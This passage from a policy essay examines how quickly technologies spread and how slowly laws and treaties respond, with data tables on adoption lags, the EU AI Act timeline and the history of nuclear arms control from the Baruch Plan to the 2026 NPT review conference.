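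The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the published version (Comin and Hobijn 2010). Countries adopted newer technologies sooner, with the average lag falling by 4.3 years for every decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or postwar globalisation. Comin and Hobijn add that the trend obviously cannot continue forever.

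These estimates group technologies by date of invention, so the selection problem may bias the estimates for recent technologies. The data end in 2003, and a country was included only if it had more than ten years of records. If the internet dates from 1983, the data would therefore leave out any country that adopted it much more than ten years later. But this cannot explain why lags became shorter among nineteenth-century technologies, which had more than a hundred years to spread before the data ended.

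Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this research to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of their results.

| Technology | Start of the count | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Textile spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
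| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lag has shortened over the long run, but more slowly than it appears from the top and bottom rows. Among technologies invented before 1990, the lag in advanced economies fell by about 0.57 percent with each later year of invention, a rate that halves it in about 120 years. In developing economies it fell faster, by 0.97 percent, which halves it in about 70 years. Digital technologies have spread quickly since 1990, while solar power and electric cars have taken decades.

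Fink and colleagues also find that the decline speeds up to 5.7 percent a year for technologies invented after 1990, but this result deserves very little weight. It comes entirely from three generations of mobile network, and for these the count begins with the first commercial launch. For solar power it begins with a laboratory cell at Bell Labs, and for electric cars with a General Motors prototype. The mobile figures therefore leave out the invention-to-application lag altogether. (The date for electric cars is odd for another reason, since Americans could buy one in 1900.)

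Some of the older figures look doubtful too. The median lag is 69 years for tractors, counting from 1892, and 51 years for fertiliser, counting from 1910. Both imply adoption in 1961, the year the United Nations' standard series of farm statistics begins. That date probably marks the start of the records rather than the start of the technology's use. Overall, only 57 percent of the estimates were plausible and precise enough for Fink and colleagues to use.

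One country with a technology may be enough to make it dangerous, so an average over 139 countries cannot show when the danger begins. The average is a better guide to how quickly a treaty must add members. According to Comin and Hobijn, steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in their sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. If a dangerous technology spread like railways, the few states that had it could make rules among themselves and admit others over several generations, but if it spread like the internet, negotiators would need to include most of the world almost from the start. Weapons may not follow either pattern, since their owners usually try to stop them from spreading.

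A technology can arrive in a country without many people there using it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) examines both arrival and use for 25 technologies. Over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries in arrival dates narrowed, while the gap in how much they used each technology widened. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a technology only about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. Intensity of use matters a great deal for economic growth, but it may hardly matter for a pathogen or a bomb.

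### From research to patents and treatments

The country studies start with an invention, but the science behind it may be much older. In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) traced citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. They found that 61 percent of the patents led back to at least one article, and 80 percent of the articles cited at least once led forward to a patent. Most of the connected patents and articles were two to four citations apart. This distance is in citations, not years, but each link usually adds time, so an invention that directly cites a recent paper may still depend on much older research.

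Studies that look only at recent science leave out discoveries that waited decades to be used, so the average lag they find is bound to be shorter than it would be for all research. For example, Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, set out to measure how long industry takes to use recent academic findings. That is a sensible way to estimate the value of current spending on universities, but it excludes those older discoveries.

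Sometimes people use a technology before the science behind it exists. Edgerton points out that people were flying before there was aeronautical engineering and taking photographs long before anyone had a theory of how photography worked. A regulator who watched scientific journals for early warnings would have missed both technologies.

Medical discoveries often take a very long time to reach patients. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed studies of how long this takes. Several found an average of about 17 years, but they measured between different points, so their agreement means less than it seems to. Following a set of discoveries forward is more informative, because it also counts the failures. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) did this with 101 articles, published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, that promised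 a new treatment or preventive measure. Twenty-seven of the discoveries had led to a published randomised trial by 2002, and five had led to a licensed treatment, only one of which was in wide use.

Part of this delay is deliberate, because medicines have to pass safety trials before doctors can prescribe them. The figures show that governments can lengthen a lag considerably when they have the authority to demand evidence first. They don't show how long a hostile group would need to misuse the same research, because it would not wait for a trial or a licence. In dual-use biology, harm may come much sooner than treatment, so short lags are a problem for defence as well as for law.

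### How long old technologies last

Edgerton objects more broadly that histories centred on invention neglect the technologies people use, many of which are old. The 1966 commission had similarly observed that steam and diesel locomotives ran side by side for at least 30 years, and that the DC-3, an airliner from the 1930s, was still flying. People also continue to improve old technologies. At the end of the twentieth century, the companies that spent the most on research and development were the carmakers General Motors and Ford.

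Because technologies stay in use for a long time, a late rule is more useful than the length of the lag suggests. If a machine would cause the same amount of harm every year for 60 years, a law that stops the harm ten years after the machine's first use prevents five sixths of the total. By Ogburn's estimate, workers' compensation laws came half a century late, but they still did a great deal of good because people were still having accidents in factories and on railways. Where harm builds up gradually, a short lag between invention and use is a reason to regulate sooner, but it doesn't mean that it is too late to regulate once people are using the technology.

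This reassurance does not apply to a weapon that could do all its damage in a single use. Such a weapon also remains dangerous long after its invention. States still have thousands of nuclear warheads, more than 80 years after the United States built the first.

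## How long laws and treaties take to respond

People may start using an invention within a few years of its discovery, but this is a problem for regulators only if rules take longer, as they often do. Governments have taken decades to restrict some hazards after the first credible warning. They have also acted within months, usually where an official already had the power to step in.

### The pacing problem

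The American law professor Gary Marchant and his colleagues gave a standard account of the pacing problem in 2011. They argued that it arises partly because legislators write laws as though circumstances won't change. In 1990 the US Congress set penalties for states with too much ozone in their air, based on the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

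Marchant's group also thought that legal institutions were slowing down. Legislatures can deal with only a few of the issues before them, often act only after a disaster, and may then leave the new statute unchanged for decades. American agencies must produce more and more analysis to issue a rule and defend it in court. Court cases also take a long time. In 2001 the appeals judges in the Microsoft antitrust case complained that they were ruling on conduct from six years earlier, which in the computer industry seemed "like an eternity".

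Most of this evidence consists of examples, or of experts in many fields saying that the law has fallen behind, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, now says about AI. Nobody has measured a rate of change for law in general to compare with the rates for chips or batteries. Outdated laws can also be too strict. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to suspect that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but Congress did not relax the clause until 1996.

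Marchant's group saw two possible responses, slowing science down or speeding the law up. They thought the first very unlikely for any technology with economic or military value, so they recommended scheduled reviews, independent commissions, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Someone can therefore believe the pacing problem is real without wanting to slow technology. But regular reviews can also delay a rule. California decided in 1990 that carmakers must start selling zero-emission cars in the 1998 model year. It reviewed the rule every two years, and the reviews led to repeated postponements.

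### Why treaties are slower still

The world has no legislature and no agency with broad powers over companies and laboratories. States can create customary law by following a practice until they come to regard it as binding, but this usually takes far too long for a new technology. That leaves treaties, which diplomats have traditionally negotiated with technical experts in a secondary role. Each state has to consent, and most then need approval at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force more than four years after states began signing it, and negotiating it had taken much longer.

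Governments also compete for new industries, so each has a reason to regulate less than it would if the others were bound by the same rules. Marchant's group considered direct global regulation of emerging technologies unrealistic because of this competition and the slowness of lawmaking. They proposed a framework convention, in which states first agree on aims, procedures and information sharing, then add detailed protocols on particular technologies as they learn more. Such a treaty can also include a quick way to update its rules, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals does. This shortens later delays, but a state that expects to dislike a future protocol can still refuse to sign it.

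### Keeping decisions reversible

The Collingridge dilemma means that regulators cannot solve the problem just by starting sooner, because they would not yet know what to regulate. Collingridge, who set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), doubted that anyone could forecast well enough, though many people take the dilemma as a case for better forecasting or strict early controls. He advised societies to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. For example, a country that builds ten small power stations one after another can change the design after the second, whereas a country that puts the same money into one giant station finds the fault only after spending all of it.

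In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn that detailed mandates for a new technology risk locking early assumptions into law.

To follow Collingridge, regulators need to know, before any harm is visible, which technologies will be hard to reverse. Sometimes they can. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* discusses CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damaged the ozone layer. Nobody suggested how they might do so until 1974, but chemists knew from the start that CFCs were artificial, broke down slowly and would spread everywhere. They could therefore have worked out that any problem would last for many years. This partly escapes the dilemma, because people may be able to judge whether a release is reversible before they know its effects. But a test for persistence would also catch many harmless substances, since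 buyers often want durability, so it is a better reason for limited trials than for an automatic ban.

### Measuring the delay

The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency asked specialists when the first credible warning about each hazard came and when regulators acted. The gap was usually years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. The table shows three of the hazards: asbestos; polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which manufacturers used in electrical equipment; and benzene, an industrial solvent that damages bone marrow.

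| Hazard | Early warning | First significant rule | Later, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspector | 1931, British dust controls (33 years) | 1999, British ban (101 years) |
| PCBs | 1937, experiments on rats | 1972, Swedish ban on "open" uses (35 years) | 1996, EU directive to eliminate them (59 years) |
| Benzene | 1897, cases in Sweden and France | 1971, US limit of 10 parts per million (74 years) | 1987, US limit of 1 part per million (90 years) |

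The length of a regulatory delay depends heavily on the starting date. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins with Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. The first British asbestos rules came 33 years after her report, but only one year after a 1930 government inquiry found lung disease in 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more.

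There is a wider choice of starting dates for PCBs. The timeline in the European Environment Agency's *PCBs and the precautionary principle* begins in 1899, with a skin disease among workers who handled related chemicals, thirty years before mass production of PCBs began. It also includes the 1968 poisoning of 1,800 people in Japan who ate contaminated rice oil. The Swedish ban came 73 years after the first event and four years after the second.

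Hindsight biases us towards choosing early starting dates when we measure delays. Deane's report looks like an obvious signal because we now know she was right, and nobody measures a delay from a warning that came to nothing. A fairer starting point is when a competent official, knowing only what people knew then, ought to have investigated. For asbestos that was probably 1906, when a London doctor told a government committee about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, and a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos mills. The British committee did not check the patient's story. Counting from 1906, the delay was 25 years, which is still very long.

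The end date of the lag also needs to be chosen carefully, because a rule in force may control very little. The 1931 asbestos regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and not the people who installed or removed asbestos. The authorities brought only two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968.

The average of these delays would not be a reliable estimate of the typical delay. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons II chapter 1 introduction* acknowledges that most of the cases are "false negatives", meaning hazards that people wrongly took to be safe, and that the first volume had no false alarms to compare them with. The cases show that long delays can happen in rich countries with capable inspectors. But they are weak evidence for the pacing problem, because asbestos barely changed in a hundred years. Governments were slow to regulate it because the diseases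 took decades to appear and the industry was profitable, and they would have been just as slow if all other technology had stood still.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is a better test because the technology it regulates was changing while legislators wrote the law. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

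| Date | Step | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | First bans apply, including one on social scoring | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 52 |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply | 64 |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, postponed from August 2026 | 80 |
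| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside other products, postponed from August 2027 | 88 |

The 40 months used in earlier calculations are therefore less than half the time needed to reach full effect. Over 88 months, a capability that improved by 25 percent a year would grow about fivefold, while one that doubled every nine months would grow more than 800-fold, if it kept up that pace.

Parliament and the member states caused only part of the delay. Companies were supposed to show compliance with the high-risk rules by following technical standards, which the Commission requested from two European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August. By October 2026 they had published one standard and were still developing the others. The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the postponements. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock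 and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement delayed the requirements without fixing this.

One large benefit of the slow drafting was that the Council and the Parliament could add a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The 2021 proposal had no such chapter, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. If they had passed the proposal within a year, they would have needed to amend it almost at once. The longest delays also affect rules on uses such as software that screens job applicants, where errors are serious but rarely catastrophic. The duties on makers of the most capable models began three years before the Act takes full effect.

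The Act's timeline is an optimistic guide to how long a treaty would take, because the EU has its own parliament and courts, and its member states can outvote one another, which states at a treaty conference usually cannot do. The EU also has a huge market, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the Act covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on sale there. One large jurisdiction can therefore regulate much of an industry without a treaty, but it cannot regulate foreign armies or companies that stay out of its market.

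### When governments move fast

The same institutions took only about seven months to pass the law that postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission submitted it on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The law had to pass before 2 August, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply, and industry had little reason to resist it because it mostly relaxed obligations.

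But the same law also added a ban. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links it to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which users had asked to undress people in photographs. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, describes a prohibition on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, effective from December 2026. The scandal broke around the start of the year, so the whole process took less than twelve months. A suitable bill was already moving through Parliament, and hardly anyone was willing to defend the product. (An app that did the same thing to photographs of women had caused an outcry in 2019. Counting from then, the delay was more than seven years.)

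Officials can act much faster when they don't need a new law. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy rules to order a halt to ChatGPT in the country at the end of March 2023, four months after its release. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash in March 2019, although that was more than four months after the first. But courts can still block them. When a study found leukaemia among benzene workers in 1977, the American workplace regulator issued an emergency limit the same year, but a court suspended it. The Supreme Court struck down the permanent version in 1980, so the strict limit was not adopted until 1987.

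The control delay is therefore short where an official already has the authority, can identify the product and can survive a court challenge. This is a reason to create emergency powers in advance for the most dangerous technologies. No international body has the kind of power over technology in general that an aviation authority has over aircraft. Researchers occasionally act before officials do, as when biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments before their 1975 meeting at Asilomar.

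### Whether new rules are necessary

Critics of new regulation often say that existing law already covers new technology. In 2007, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses offered a way to test this claim by identifying four problems that can arise when technology changes: a new risk may call for a new restriction, it may be unclear how existing law applies, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or a rule may have become obsolete. If none of these problems arises, no new law is needed. Theft law, for example, already covers stealing an electric car.

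According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, existing legislation gives some protection against AI but not enough. Its example is a job applicant who suspects unfair treatment by a system whose decisions nobody can explain. Discrimination is already illegal, so the problem is mostly in applying the existing law, and a duty to keep records might solve it.

Existing laws that act only after harm has occurred work worst when the harm is irreparable. A British surgeon breathed asbestos from damaged pipes beneath the London hospital where he trained and worked between 1966 and 1973. He died of cancer at 47, and his family won £1.15 million in 2000. Liability law compensated his family, but the threat of liability came decades too late to make anyone repair the pipes.

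Old laws can prevent irreversible harm from new technology if they require permission before use. The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, but American officials kept it off general sale under a 1938 law that required the manufacturer to satisfy them that it was safe. A court in one country can't provide the same protection against a laboratory in another, so old laws are a much stronger argument against new domestic regulation than against new global regulation.

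### Whether it pays to wait

A second objection is that rules written later are better. Marchant's own group thought in 2011 that regulating nanotechnology would be premature, since nobody could yet define it well or say what its risks were. The late addition of general-purpose models to the AI Act supports this view, as does the Delaney Clause, which Congress wrote before scientists understood how widespread carcinogens were.

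Waiting to regulate helps only if someone studies the risk in the meantime. Deane pointed out in 1898 that reliable statistics on deaths would settle whether asbestos was harming workers, but nobody properly studied the health of asbestos workers until the 1930 inquiry. For decades, people took the lack of evidence of harm to mean that asbestos was safe.

Even diligent researchers may learn too slowly. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, so by the time a study shows that past conditions were deadly, factories have reduced the dust and the industry can reply that the new conditions are safe. Nobody can check that for another few decades, by which time conditions have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". In 1906 the London doctor reassured the committee that factories were now taking care over dust, and in the 1960s researchers suggested much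 the same about a regulated factory.

Waiting can do great harm in such cases. By 1965, scientists broadly accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a rare cancer. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that a Dutch ban that year would have spared about 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace, which is not a neutral party. The Netherlands did not ban asbestos until 1993. A late rule also cannot help people who have already breathed the dust.

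### Resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against acting early. He distinguished anticipation, preventing dangers before they occur, from resilience, coping with them once they do. Because people cannot predict most dangers, he argued, they will waste much of what they spend on anticipation, whereas money, knowledge and flexible institutions are useful whatever happens. He also argued that societies learn what is safe by trying things. If a regulator forbids every trial that nobody can prove harmless, societies don't gain that knowledge, and people die whom new technology would have saved.

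He was right that caution can cause deaths. Asbestos itself protected people from fire, but the medical journal *The Lancet* was badly wrong to argue in 1967 that it "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". Researchers later projected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths from asbestos in the EU over about 35 years, and mineral wool, an alternative, had been insulating American oil refineries since the 1940s. Still, regulators will ban too much if they ignore the people a technology protects.

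Trial and error depends on noticing mistakes before they become too large, and most of Wildavsky's advice assumes that people will notice in time to change course. Suppose that 1,000 people start using a product and the number doubles every year. If the harm shows up after one year, about 2,000 people have used it. If it takes twenty years, more than a billion have. Rapid growth and harm that is slow to appear are much worse together than either is alone.

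Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. The hardest case is a danger that people cannot predict well and could not survive or undo. The two approaches can work together here, because a regulator can allow trials but limit their size until the results are known. Drug regulators do this when they make companies test a medicine on a few dozen volunteers before thousands of patients. This works because harm to one volunteer does not spread to others. It would not work for an engineered virus that spreads between people, because a trial outside a sealed laboratory could not be kept small.

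## Nuclear weapons and the failed plan for international control

The atomic bomb is the most important historical test of the case for global regulation. Scientists warned governments about the bomb before anyone had used it. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed an international authority to control the technology, but the negotiations had failed by the end of 1946. States later accepted a weaker system of inspections, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than many people feared in the 1960s.

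### From discovery to use in 80 months

In December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium struck by neutrons produced much lighter elements. Within weeks, physicists explained that the nuclei were splitting, a process they called fission.

| Date | Step | Months after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann's experiment in Berlin | 0 |
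| March 1940 | Two physicists in Britain calculate that a bomb needs only a few kilograms of uranium-235 | 15 |
| October 1941 | The American bomb project begins | 34 |
| December 1942 | A reactor in Chicago sustains the first chain reaction | 48 |
| July 1945 | The United States tests a bomb in New Mexico | 79 |
| August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 80 |

Few discoveries are put to use as quickly as nuclear fission was, and only one country did it that quickly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all started bomb programmes, but only the American one, which absorbed the British, succeeded before the war ended. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb almost eleven years after fission was discovered, and Britain nearly fourteen years after.

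The atomic bomb is a poor guide to how quickly discoveries usually reach use. The United States spent about $2 billion and built several kinds of production plant at once without waiting to learn which worked best, which few companies could afford to do. The *General Summary* in the government's official history of the project reports that plants of several types were running by the end of June 1945. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, opened in June 1954. That was fifteen and a half years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, close to the 14-year average that Lynn found for innovations of the period.

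Counted from October 1941, the lag was only 46 months, slightly longer than the AI Act took to enter into force. But legislators could not have used that time to prepare, because hardly any of them knew about the project. Secrecy also made the early warnings less effective. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over its control. Bohr left the second meeting believing that he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt saw him mainly as a possible security risk.

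### The Franck Report

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a secret memorandum. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not protect itself by keeping the bomb secret, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, or by monopolizing the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and would probably find some. The report added that a larger arsenal would not bring safety, because a rival that expected to lose a long arms race would be tempted to strike first. The only alternative the scientists saw to international control was to scatter American industry and the populations of the big cities across the country.

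The Franck Report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and eight to ten to draw level. The first Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one. Few official forecasts were as accurate. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked suitable uranium, and one American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

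Franck's committee also warned that a surprise attack on a Japanese city would destroy the trust an agreement needed. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Even if control was impossible, the committee thought the United States should keep the bomb hidden for as long as it could, because the race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". The government used the bomb without a demonstration, and the Soviet Union then accelerated its own programme. A demonstration would probably have had a similar effect, since it too would have shown that the bomb worked.

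Franck and colleagues suggested two methods of international control. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for a bomb, but this would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could produce as much uranium as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound. The committee believed that only a lack of trust stood in the way of an agreement, since every country would dread nuclear war. This political forecast was much less accurate than the committee's technical ones.

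### An authority to own the dangerous stages

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to prepare an American proposal. A board of five consultants did most of the work. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, and its leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer. (Between the wars, reformers had made similar proposals for aviation. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, discusses a history of this "technological internationalism", which covers both aircraft and atomic energy.)

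The board first tried to design an inspection system, but decided that inspection alone would fail. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) pointed out that the routes to a power station and a bomb are almost the same for much of the way, so an inspector who finds a country enriching uranium has to judge its intentions. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as check the accounts. Talented scientists would not want such dreary work, and an agency that did no research of its own would soon fail to recognise new ways of cheating.

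The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed barring countries from the dangerous work. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and would conduct its own research, including research on explosives. Countries could still use safer reactors and radioactive materials under licence. If a country then opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be a "red light", whatever the country said it was for. Inspectors would only have to find out whether a forbidden activity existed, and other governments would have time to react before the country had a bomb.

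The plan depended on controlling uranium, which is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction and occurs in rich deposits only under certain geological conditions. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with the help of uranium. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly harder if people could extract atomic energy from clay or iron. They wrongly thought that nobody would be able to maintain fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered it as well.

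The plan also included safeguards in case the system broke down. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no single country could seize them all. The plan was weaker on "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it useless in a bomb. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release issued twelve days after the plan became public, describes how Groves convened scientists to examine how much safety this offered. Zaidi and Dafoe consider denaturing technically impossible, which seems too harsh. Diluting uranium works, although a country with an enrichment plant can reverse it. There is no comparable protection for ordinary reactor plutonium.

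### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and rewrote the plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different treaty.

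| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The international authority owns them | Private industry runs them under supervision | Countries keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in a late stage | The United States gives them up in a late stage | Their owner destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
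| Violations | Early warning lets other countries respond | Swift punishment, which no country can veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law, and the Security Council veto remains |

Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that the plan required it to reveal both first. The United States would meanwhile keep its bombs and could still withdraw. Gromyko's plan had the opposite defect, because the United States would have disarmed early and relied on other countries to police themselves.

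The commission voted on Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946. Ten members supported it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. That was enough to stop the plan, since it needed Soviet cooperation and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The commission still existed when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) notes that the commission ended in 1952.

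### Why the plan failed

One explanation for the failure is that Baruch changed the plan. The original, as Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it, relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, and Baruch turned the talks into a quarrel over abolishing the veto. Acheson and others thought this quarrel was pointless. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it regardless of the Security Council's rules, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not help. Baruch's changes certainly made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept.

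But Stalin would probably have rejected the original plan too. After Hiroshima he was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspections on Soviet territory. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. Many American officials were also unwilling to surrender the bomb, which they saw as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army in Europe. They also underestimated the urgency because they expected the American monopoly to last many years.

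The 1972 foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a study published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the plan a serious attempt at control. It began as one, but by mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

The most general obstacle was that inspection could be dangerous. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to strike the Soviet Union, and several American generals, along with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured using or threatening force before the Soviets had a bomb. Openness would also have exposed how few atomic bombs the United States had. In January 1946 its military planners assumed it had 196, when it had about seven.

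The order of the steps caused a similar problem because only one side had the bomb, so any timetable left one side or the other vulnerable during the transition. This supports von Neumann's view that states can create a strong authority only after settling the conflicts that make that authority necessary.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning the plan would probably have failed even without several of these obstacles. They think better policymaking would not have saved the plan, though Stalin's death in 1945 or a more even balance of military power might have. That seems right, but we cannot tell from one case how much each obstacle mattered, and historians know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. We can learn little about other technologies from Baruch's vanity or Stalin's character, but the difficulty with inspection is likely to return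 whenever rivals want to check one another's military secrets.

### Inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses the method that the Acheson-Lilienthal board had rejected. Countries own their mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and the agency inspects them. Its work resembles the bookkeeping that Franck's committee suggested. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records, take measurements, and install seals and cameras. They try to detect in good time whether enough material for a bomb has gone missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

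The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made these inspections mandatory for most of the world. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

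In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, even counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb. Five countries tested a bomb in the first 19 years of the nuclear age. In the six decades since, only Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have built arsenals and kept them, bringing the total to nine, although many more countries now have the necessary skills and industry. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons they inherited.

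The treaty explains only part of this. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so his numbers were more a warning than a forecast. Bombs are also expensive, and several countries that could have built them relied on American protection or gave up under American pressure. But inspections probably helped, because a country can more easily do without the bomb if it has good evidence that its neighbours are doing the same.

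The failures follow a pattern the board foresaw. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq joined, and the IAEA inspected the sites Iraq declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium in secret, partly by a method the Americans had used in the 1940s. The agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accept them.

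### The treaty in 2026

The parties review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.

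*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock, like those in 2015 and 2022, to a single regional dispute. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. The negotiating record supports this, since the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had also expired. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses.

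The treaty's obligations remain in force even when a conference fails. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting damage. In 1946 the Soviet Union feared that inspections would help an enemy choose its targets, and other governments may now conclude that accepting inspectors offers little protection from attack. They may equally conclude that Iran brought the attacks on itself by failing to cooperate fully with inspectors.

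### How much control was realistic

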